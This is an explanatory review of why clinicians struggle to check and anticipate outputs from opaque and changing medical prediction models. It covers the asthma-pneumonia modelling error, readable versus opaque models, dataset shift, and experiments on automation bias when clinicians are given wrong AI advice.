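# Why clinicians struggle to check and predict the outputs of opaque and changing medical AI

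## How a clinician checks a model, and what gets in the way

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that draws conclusions about patients from data such as laboratory results, clinical notes and scans. Much of it consists of predictive models, which use a patient's findings to produce a diagnosis, a risk estimate or an alarm. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use, estimates a person's risk of heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Other models warn a ward team that a patient may soon need intensive care. The clinician still makes the decision, and so has to judge how much weight to give the output. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) describes harm both from overlooking outputs and from relying on them too much. Doctors who hear the same alert many times a day grow numb to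 it and may miss an important one. They can also accept the software's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence themselves, which is called automation bias.

### Testing an output and anticipating it

A clinician can decide how much weight to give a model's output in two ways. One is to check the output against the patient's findings, what medicine knows about how the disease works, and the diagnosis the clinician has reached unaided. The other is to anticipate the output, by learning through long use which kinds of case the system tends to get right and which it tends to get wrong. The working picture users form this way is called a mental model. A clinician can check an output without having used the system before. Anticipating takes a good deal of experience, but it can help even when the clinician has no idea how the system reached its answer.

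Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, give an example of testing under good conditions. A doctor favours one treatment and a model recommends another. She looks at how the model reached its recommendation and finds that the patient's ethnicity counted towards it. She reads further, learns of a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. If she had found instead that the model mistakenly tied a disease to ethnicity, she would have had grounds to overrule it. An opaque model could have made the same recommendation, but she could not have investigated the basis for it and could only have deferred to it or rejected it.

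Lim and colleagues grant that a hospital can establish an opaque model's reliability without any of this, by comparing a large set of its outputs with known results. That answers the worry that nobody should rely on such a model at all, but it helps less with an individual patient. If a model is right for 95 patients in 100, the doctor cannot tell from that figure whether her patient is one of the other five. In the thesis *Data over dialogue* (2025), Joshua Hatherley disputes the philosopher Alex John London's case for putting accuracy first. Hatherley argues that better technical accuracy does not guarantee better health for patients, and that clinicians may have good reason to prefer a less accurate model that they can understand. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), Hatherley adds that the relevant measure is how well clinician and model perform together, and that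 only experiments can settle whether the understandable model does better on that measure.

Checking an AI tool's result takes work when the result comes without reasons. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists at a major American hospital using AI tools to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and determine bone age. In all three departments the tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than before. Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the results in their final diagnoses. They made the effort to relate each result to their own reading, though their working day was already too full. Radiologists in the other two departments either ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection.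 This is one hospital, but it suggests that clinicians can still check an opaque tool's results, and that many busy clinicians will skip doing so because of the effort involved.

### Why nobody can read a model's reasons

Developers train a model on records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The model is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at arbitrary values. A training program feeds in a small batch of records, compares the outputs with what happened to those patients, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the outputs fit the records well. Nobody writes down a rule such as "fever with a fast pulse raises the risk". If the finished model follows something like that rule, the rule is spread across many parameters.

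A model is opaque when people cannot tell from inspecting it why it gives a particular output for a particular input. Hatherley calls this inference opacity, to distinguish it from training opacity, where experts cannot tell how the training data led to the parameters' final values. Training is opaque because its result depends on very small details, including the order of the records, so the same records in another order can produce a substantially different model. Single outputs are opaque because of the model's size. A doctor can follow a score that adds two points for age over 65 and one for diabetes, because she can do the whole sum in her head. A deep neural network, the type of model behind most software that reads medical images, can have millions of parameters. Seeing all of them would not explain an output to her or anyone else, because the output depends on how they act together.

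A doctor struggles to test a result without seeing how the model produced it. Developers also cannot see how training shapes the model's outputs, so when they later retrain it, they cannot foresee which outputs will change.

Some software tries to explain a model's result, for instance by colouring the regions of a scan that most influenced it. These explanations only approximate the model's calculation. Hatherley points to experiments in which such tools produced reassuring pictures even for untrained networks.

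### Two meanings of accuracy

To anticipate a model's outputs, a clinician needs some sense of how accurate it is, and a model can be accurate in one way and badly off in another. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures only how well the model ranks patients. Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them will turn out to have the condition.

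*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can have a high AUC even when its risk estimates are badly wrong. Its example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and reached an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing every estimated risk by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because the women would stay in the same order. But a woman with an estimated risk of 90% would then appear at 0.9%, well below the 10% at which experts often start to recommend more extensive surgery. A model can also have a modest AUC when its risk estimates are correct. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (van Dalen, 2026) reports a simulation of 100,000 people in which every risk score was exactly true and the scores followed a bell curve. The AUC was only 0.67, a value that researchers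 label anything from poor to fair.

Another measure, for models that raise alarms, is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. Clinicians probably notice this measure most, since they have to answer the alarms.

### Locked models, adaptive models and shifting data

Developers fix a locked model's parameters before use, and it returns the same output for the same input until someone replaces it. An adaptive model keeps learning from new data during clinical use. When Hatherley and Sparrow wrote, regulators had approved only locked models, though the US Food and Drug Administration was considering adaptive ones. The agency now authorises some plans for later changes together with the device.

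In practice much depends on how the makers look after a model once it is in use, and Hatherley distinguishes three regimes:

- *Conventional updating.* The makers revise the model infrequently, after a user reports a fault or an occasional audit finds one, and gather new data for each revision as the need arises.
- *Dynamic updating.* Someone monitors performance all the time, but each revision is still a separate event.
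- *Continuous updating.* Monitoring, data collection and retraining form a single loop that never stops, and its purpose is to improve the model as well as to maintain it.

The scheme goes back to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which calls a model "dynamic" if it keeps adapting as data on new patients arrive. Hatherley calls this continuous updating. The paper also gives examples of slower updating. QRISK's makers update it every year, and the second version of EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of heart surgery, came some 13 years after the first.

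When models can change, a clinician may meet two kinds of difference in their outputs. In what Hatherley and Sparrow call diachronic evolution, a system gives different outputs for the same input at different dates, because it has learned or because someone has updated it. In synchronic variation, copies of one system at different hospitals, or in different patients, give different outputs for the same input at the same date. This happens when each copy learns from local data. Hospitals differ in their patients, record-keeping and habits, and small differences in training data can have large effects, so the copies' outputs diverge. If the maker updates all copies together on the same data, they stay alike. Hatherley and Sparrow thought synchronic variation deserved more attention than earlier writers had given it, partly because a regulator would have to monitor every copy as well as every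 version.

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a model was developed on and the data it receives in use. It can change a model's accuracy even when the model's parameters have not changed. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) sorts its causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Technology changes when a hospital adopts a new system of diagnostic codes. Population and setting change when a city hospital buys rural practices and begins to admit their patients. Behaviour changes when a celebrity falls ill and people with few or no symptoms come in asking for tests. In each case the model still produces the same outputs from the same inputs, but those outputs fit the patients less well than before.

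Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered their parameters or alarm thresholds. One of them predicted which ward patients would need intensive care within 24 hours. In the first six months its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, hardly changed, from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. (A slope of 1 is ideal; below 1, high risks come out too high and low risks too low.) Later the AUC fell to 0.78 and the slope to 0.71. Two other models also lost calibration more clearly than ranking ability. The fourth, which worked from scans, lost more of its ranking ability, and its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.79. Changes in the patient population explained little of the loss of calibration, which was more closely associated with missing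 or late inputs, such as laboratory values still pending when the model ran. This is an association in four systems, but it means that a model can get worse while the patients on the ward look much the same.

The usual remedy for dataset shift is to update the model, so a hospital that wants to keep its model accurate has to accept some changes to it over time.

### One patient, two dates, two hospitals

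A hypothetical 61-year-old woman with long-standing kidney disease has chest pain. Her electrocardiogram shows nothing unusual, but a blood test detects troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The model accepts only a yes or no for whether troponin is detectable, so the doctor enters yes.

In March, at the first hospital, the model puts the patient's risk of a heart attack at 30%. The doctor had thought it lower, because the pain gets worse when she presses on the chest wall, which points to a strained muscle. She can only partly test the output because the model is opaque, so she can't tell whether it has picked up a pattern she missed or given too much weight to the troponin. She is better able to anticipate the output, because after a year with this model she knows that it overestimates risk in patients with kidney disease, who often have some troponin in the blood anyway.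 She discounts the figure, repeats the blood test and sends the patient home.

The maker updated the model in June. When the patient returns in September with the same pain and findings, the doctor makes the same entries, but the output is now 12%. She can no longer anticipate the model's error, because she learned about its fault with kidney patients from the old version. If the update has already corrected that fault, discounting the figure again would make her too confident that the heart is healthy. Testing cannot make up for this, because although the new figure is closer to her own opinion, she cannot tell why it fell. Hatherley calls this difficulty update opacity.

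That same day the patient goes to a second hospital, where the doctor also works shifts. The copy of the model there has been learning from local patients, and it gives 22% for the same entries. Neither copy was updated between the two readings, so the difference isn't due to a change over time. The doctor's experience at the first hospital helps her little in predicting what this copy will produce. She also can't conclude that one of the figures is a mistake just because they differ, since each copy may be well calibrated for the patients it usually serves.

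Now suppose the model is locked. It gives 30% in March, in September and at both hospitals, so the doctor's experience with it seems as reliable as ever. Over the summer, however, the laboratory has switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a change that Finlayson and colleagues list among the causes of dataset shift. The new test detects amounts that the old one missed, so many people with healthy hearts now have a "detectable" result, and fewer of the patients who score 30% are having a heart attack. The doctor can still predict the number, but she now overestimates the risk it indicates, and nothing on the screen shows the error. Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to note when a model's predictions differ from their own judgement, and to ask often whether anything in their practice has recently changed. The advice is sensible, but it depends on testing the model, which opacity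 has already made less effective.

### Whether medicine copes with this already

Clinicians are used to change. They train throughout their careers because guidelines and treatments change, and those who work at several hospitals learn that each sets up its equipment differently. Hatherley and Sparrow accept this, but they expect more trouble from adaptive models because such a model can change faster than earlier diagnostic tools did, without anyone intervening or overseeing it. They suggest that clinicians may not be able to keep up, but they do not measure how quickly clinicians adjust. The argument is weak for a calculator that its makers refit once a year, since some guidelines change as often. It is much stronger for models that update continuously, which Jenkins and colleagues in 2021 still found to be rare in healthcare.

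## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Hospital care was expensive, and people with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan et al., 1995) describes the planned tool as a model that doctors would consult when unsure whether to admit a patient, ideally one simple enough to work out on paper. The project trained several kinds of model, and at least one rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Sending asthma patients home on that advice could have killed some of them. The researchers noticed the problem because one of their methods produced rules that a person could read.

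### The records and the models

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia in 78 American hospitals. Each record held 46 findings from the start of the stay, including age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. It also showed whether the patient died in hospital, and about 11% did. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

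The team used each model to select the patients with the best predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of them had died. When about 30% of patients were selected, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, for every model. The eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. The neural network did well, but not reliably better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each finding by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

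Rich Caruana, a member of the project, later described a clearer lead for the network. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives it an AUC advantage of about 0.02 on these patients, and an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on a second set of records. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports the same 0.86 and 0.77 for models trained on 1,601 patients to predict death, severe complications or certain emergencies needing intensive care. But logistic regression had reached 0.83 with only 1,200 training patients and fell to 0.77 when the team added the rest, possibly because of how it selected variables. A program that learned readable rules reached 0.85, and the difference between it and the network could easily be chance. The researchers therefore gave up less accuracy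 by setting the network aside than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests.

### How a true pattern became a dangerous rule

The rule-learning program searched the records for rules of the form "if a patient has these findings, predict this outcome". According to Caruana and colleagues, one rule it found was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

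The rule still described the records correctly. Because doctors knew the danger, they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. With early and intensive treatment, they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The 46 findings included asthma but not the treatment that followed, so the models linked the better survival to asthma itself.

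The models estimated a patient's risk of dying under the care hospitals usually gave, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk at home. The two risks are often correlated, and Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that their method assumed a patient very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. This assumption fails for asthma patients, because their low risk depends on the treatment that a "low risk" score would lead the doctor to withhold.

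Better data would not easily have solved this. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have shown how their outcomes differed, but Cooper and colleagues considered such a trial unethical because some very ill people would have been sent home. The second set of records did include patients treated at home. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the test patients in that set, and only five of them had a bad outcome. But hospitals had admitted 132 of the 394, and the team had to assume that these patients would have done equally well at home.

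Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care, and the project's 1995 and 1997 papers do not include the asthma rule. The explanation therefore relies largely on participants' recollections. The evidence for the pattern itself is stronger, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in the same records two decades later.

The team could have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients, but decided not to use it because they could not know what else needed repair. The network had surely learned the same asthma pattern as the rule learner, and it might have learned others that no readable rule had exposed. Caruana and colleagues suggest, for example, that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The team used logistic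 regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was in a single weight that anyone could see and change.

### A risk built from readable curves

Logistic regression is easy to read partly because it is rigid. Each extra year of age has to add the same amount to the score, unless someone first divides age into bands by hand. Caruana and colleagues used a more flexible method, the generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each finding and adds up the values:

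log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the patient's risk of death, b is a baseline, and each f is the curve for one finding x. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of dying, a scale on which contributions add up. The pneumonia model also had ten terms for pairs of findings, such as age with cancer, which a reader can view as coloured maps.

A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. The age curve contributes −0.27 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 at 86. If every other term were zero, the younger patient's risk would be 7.8% and the older patient's 13.6%. A doctor can add the terms for all the other findings in the same way and see exactly how the model reached its total.

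Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on these records. The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana reported that the additive model was also as accurate as the best neural networks the team had trained on the data in the 1990s.

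The old error was easy to see in the asthma graph, where having asthma lowered the risk score. An expert can set that term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. Caruana advises keeping a suspect finding in the model during training, probably because findings overlap. If the developers leave asthma out, the curve for wheezing may absorb part of the pattern, where it is harder to recognise.

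The records cannot show how high the corrected asthma term should be, so someone has to set it using medical knowledge. The correction may even lower the model's measured accuracy on the old records, because asthma patients in those records did survive more often. Caruana points out that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen under usual care.

The curves also take work to interpret. They showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that both patterns had the same cause as the asthma pattern. The 1990s team had noticed neither pattern, although it had readable models. Labels can also mislead, since the 2015 paper refers to a history of chest pain, while the 1997 list of findings has pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself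 can cause. The matching lists suggest that these are the same variable. If so, a doctor would need to know that before deciding whether the curve was wrong.

### What a clinician could have noticed from the scores

If the hospital had used the neural network and shown doctors only its scores, one surprisingly low score would not have led a doctor to suspect that asthma had lowered it. For example, the network might have put the risk of death at 4% for a patient with asthma and pneumonia. The doctor might have expected a higher figure, but the score combined 46 findings, and the patient's youth or normal blood tests could also have explained it.

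A clinician could find the error by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. If adding asthma lowered the risk, she would have good reason to distrust the score. This test works on an opaque model, but she would have to suspect asthma and have time to try it. The result would also apply only to that patient, since the effect of asthma on a network's score can depend on the patient's other findings.

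Long experience with the network could make a doctor more likely to trust its mistaken scores. As long as she ignored the low scores and admitted her asthma patients, they would get intensive treatment and most would survive, so the scores would seem correct. Doctors would discover the error only if they followed the scores, and even then one doctor might see too few deaths to recognise a pattern. A doctor's medical knowledge would be a better guide to these patients' risk than the network's record, because intensive treatment had already lowered the risk of the patients in that record.

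The Pittsburgh models were locked, so a careful reading before use could have covered all their later outputs. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that an adaptive model could develop this kind of error after a hospital starts using it. For example, if a ward started treating pneumonia patients with kidney disease more intensively, their survival might improve, and the model could learn that kidney disease lowers risk.

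### Explanations added afterwards

Developers can also leave the opaque model as it is and use a second program to explain its outputs, an approach called post-hoc explanation. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses two such tools, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate which findings most affected the model's output for records similar to that patient's. SHAP divides the difference between the patient's score and an average score among the findings, by estimating how much the score changes when each finding is added to different combinations of the others.

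Either tool might well have exposed the asthma error if it had existed in the 1990s. But LIME's weighted sum is a simpler model fitted to the original model's outputs, and it can be wrong where the original model curves sharply or combines findings in unusual ways. SHAP's result depends on what counts as average and on how the program fills in the findings it leaves out. Xu and colleagues note that both tools are sensitive to such choices and to small changes in the input, so two reasonable set-ups can give a doctor different explanations of the same score.

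The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this limit is unavoidable. An explanation that matched the model for every patient would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must be wrong for some patients, and a doctor cannot tell whether hers is one of them. An additive model avoids this problem because doctors can see the actual numbers it adds up to make a prediction. But neither the explanation nor those numbers show why asthma is associated with survival. Finding the reason required knowing how hospitals treated asthma patients.

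### Whether to insist on models people can read

Rudin concludes that developers should build readable models from the start for high-stakes decisions. The pneumonia results support this, since the readable model was as accurate as the opaque ones. Hatherley, Sparrow and their colleague Mark Howard would accept some loss of accuracy to make a model readable, partly because clinicians may not use a model they cannot understand.

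Alex John London takes the opposite view. According to *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025), he argues that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without knowing why it works, and that much of medicine is like this. He concludes that if doctors accept treatments because of their results, they should accept models on the same basis, and that producing good results should count for more than being able to explain them. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine keeps trying to establish causes, including through randomised trials, rather than simply accepting such gaps in its knowledge.

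That reply doesn't much help a doctor who has to decide today, but the asthma case suggests a better one. Randomised trials can show that lithium itself causes patients to improve, even if nobody knows how. The pneumonia models had no comparable evidence. They were highly accurate on patients who had already received hospital care, even though some of their advice would have been dangerous.

A defender of London's position can answer that this was the wrong test of accuracy. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial comparing doctors who had the model with doctors who did not, which could measure harm without anyone reading the model. But reading the asthma term takes a few minutes and puts nobody at risk, whereas a trial would need many patients to reveal harm confined to people with asthma, and some of them would be harmed before the trial detected it.

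So the disagreement depends largely on what evidence a hospital has. A good trial of the model in its intended use makes opacity less worrying. A hospital with only an accuracy figure from old records has much stronger grounds to insist on a readable model. Readable models are also easier to build from named findings such as age and asthma than from the pixels of a scan, which mean little individually.

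### Readable models that keep learning

If a readable model keeps learning, its curves or rules can change, so someone has to check them again after each update. Two designs from 2026 are meant to make this rechecking easier.

In *Tree of Concepts*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the rules fixed while the rest of the model learns. They train a small decision tree, which sorts patients into groups using up to four yes-or-no questions about their findings. They then freeze the tree, so each group keeps the same definition. They train a neural network to assign patients to the groups, because a tree's sharp cut-offs work poorly when the patient population changes. A final layer turns those assignments into a risk. Updates change only the network and the final layer.

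One test used intensive care records from four successive periods between 2001 and 2012 to predict death in hospital. All the models in this comparison also retrained on a sample of older records:

| Model | Average AUC on the current period | Average AUC on earlier periods |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Concepts | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| XGBoost (opaque, many trees) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.71 | 0.61 |

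The gain over the ordinary tree is large. The lead over XGBoost is small enough to be due to chance, but matching an opaque method while keeping fixed rules is still useful.

The design is harder to interpret than it first appears. Across the datasets, the network's top choice of group matched the frozen tree's for 81% to 91% of patients. For the rest, a doctor shown the network's choice would see a rule that her patient does not meet. An update can also attach a different risk to the same rule, so she may understand the rule and still not know why the score changed. Cho and colleagues did not test whether clinicians find the rules helpful, and their method assumes that the hospital keeps recording the same findings.

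Xu and colleagues make the whole model a short program of readable rules. A language model drafts the program from statistics on the training data and from medical knowledge, then makes small edits in response to errors. The system keeps the valid versions, so a reviewer can compare the old rules with the new ones. When a hospital adds or drops a measurement, the system starts from the last validated program. They report accuracy comparable to leading methods, with the clearest advantages on small datasets and rare outcomes. However, they tested adaptation to new measurements only in a simulation.

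Such a system might use medical knowledge to reject the asthma rule in its first draft. But its later edits depend on errors in the records, and in the Pittsburgh records a rule that asthma raises risk would look like an error. A doctor would still have to read each new version and recognise when a rule that fits the data is unsafe.

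## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong outputs

A clinician on a ward gets one output about one patient, often while busy with others, whereas a developer checking the pneumonia model's asthma curve for mistakes has time to think. To test whether clinicians notice wrong outputs, researchers give them written patient cases, called vignettes, with advice that is wrong in some of the cases. The researchers know the correct diagnoses, so they can measure how much wrong advice lowers the clinicians' accuracy.

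### Biased advice about patients with respiratory failure

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs can no longer keep the gases in the blood at safe levels. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants judged separately how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were to be a cause, because some patients have more than one of these conditions.

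Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0% on two vignettes without AI. Six more vignettes included a model's rating for each condition. Three used a standard model, and three used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

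The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the participants to also see explanations, which were heatmaps laid over the X-ray to mark the areas that had most influenced the model. When a biased model had in effect detected old age, the heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as bones that had thinned with age.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
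|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | – |
| Standard model | about 76% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | about 77% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | about 62% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | about 64% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done nothing or helped moderately. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faulty explanations obvious and had expected participants who saw them to stop relying on the model. The heatmaps did show the real fault, but clinicians had to infer from them that a model relying on bones was probably not detecting pneumonia. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

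A tool can also help on average while harming one group. If all errors count equally, the 2.9-point gain and the 11.3-point loss cancel out when about one patient in five gets biased advice. Overall accuracy could therefore rise at a hospital where fewer than one in five patients are over 80, even though those patients would get worse diagnoses.

The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and they answered an online survey with no real patients at risk. Tiredness can explain at most a small share of the later errors. Although participants did the baseline vignettes first, their accuracy rose in the later vignettes that used the standard model.

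### Hiding the wrong predictions

If clinicians cannot spot a wrong prediction, a system might withhold its low-confidence predictions and leave those decisions to the clinician. Developers call this selective prediction, and they usually test it by assuming that a clinician who gets no prediction will decide exactly as she would have without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption with 259 clinicians and the same three conditions.

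Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six had at least one prediction marked as potentially harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw a message in place of each marked prediction, saying that the model deferred to them. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to mark, so they marked every wrong one, which no real system could do. They also marked a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. The results below cover only decisions with a marked prediction.

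| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Left untreated despite needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still left too many patients untreated. That may be the worse error for these patients, since delaying antibiotics for pneumonia can be dangerous. Every clinician in the second group had confirmed that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still took it as a "no", or that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred. Knowing that a model has assessed a patient can therefore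 affect a clinician's judgement even when the model gives no answer.

### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

Large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give advice in ordinary prose, usually with reasons, so a doctor has more to check than with a bare score. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included evaluating its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

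Half the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Reviewers scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the inserted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group with inserted errors.

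The trial had no group working without the chatbot, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline, their accuracy when working alone. Correct advice made a correct decision much more likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The two Jabbour experiments also found that wrong advice lowered accuracy below baseline, so it does harm beyond the loss of good advice.

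### Trials in which clinicians did better with AI

Other trials relied on the mistakes a system made on its own instead of planting errors, and in some of them AI helped. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a trial in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment, the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The gain might be smaller in an ordinary clinic, because the cases were deliberately difficult and the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. One of the study's authors is affiliated with the company that makes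 the assistant.

Unlike most of the others, this study also recorded the assistant's suggestions in consultations where the doctor could not see them. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time if it was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. Much of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore have happened without the doctor seeing it, probably because difficult cases mislead doctors and software in similar ways, so counting every shared error as automation bias would overestimate the problem. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, since its interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8.

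The best evidence that explanations help comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown the single diagnosis.

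Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists detect GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases if they saw the list and in 30% if they saw the reasoning. Those who saw almost no explanation adopted it just as rarely, in 25% to 31% of cases. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct answers. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, getting 80% of cases right instead of 75%. The reasoning no longer had a significant effect when the team looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, although a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured it.

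Clinicians can also lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists in Spitzer's experiment. An article in Medical Economics links such results to algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency seems to be strongest among highly trained experts. A warning that only made doctors more suspicious of AI could lead them to reject more correct advice, so they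 need a way to tell which outputs to doubt.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A program trained to tell from a doctor's notes whether she had the chatbot's help did little better than chance. This suggests that doctors were not copying wholesale, but it is weaker evidence about rare errors, because a doctor could accept a few wrong assessments without changing the overall pattern of her notes.

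### Why wrong outputs get through

One likely reason clinicians miss wrong outputs is anchoring, in which people start from a suggestion and adjust too little. In Jabbour's 2025 experiment, clinicians read the case before the predictions appeared but recorded their diagnoses only afterwards, so they had not committed to a view of their own. Asking them to write down a diagnosis first might protect them from anchoring, but it could also reduce the benefit of the predictions. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which computer suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early, but made little difference once doctors had formed their own hypotheses. They also suspect that a list of five diagnoses looks complete to doctors, who then stop considering others.

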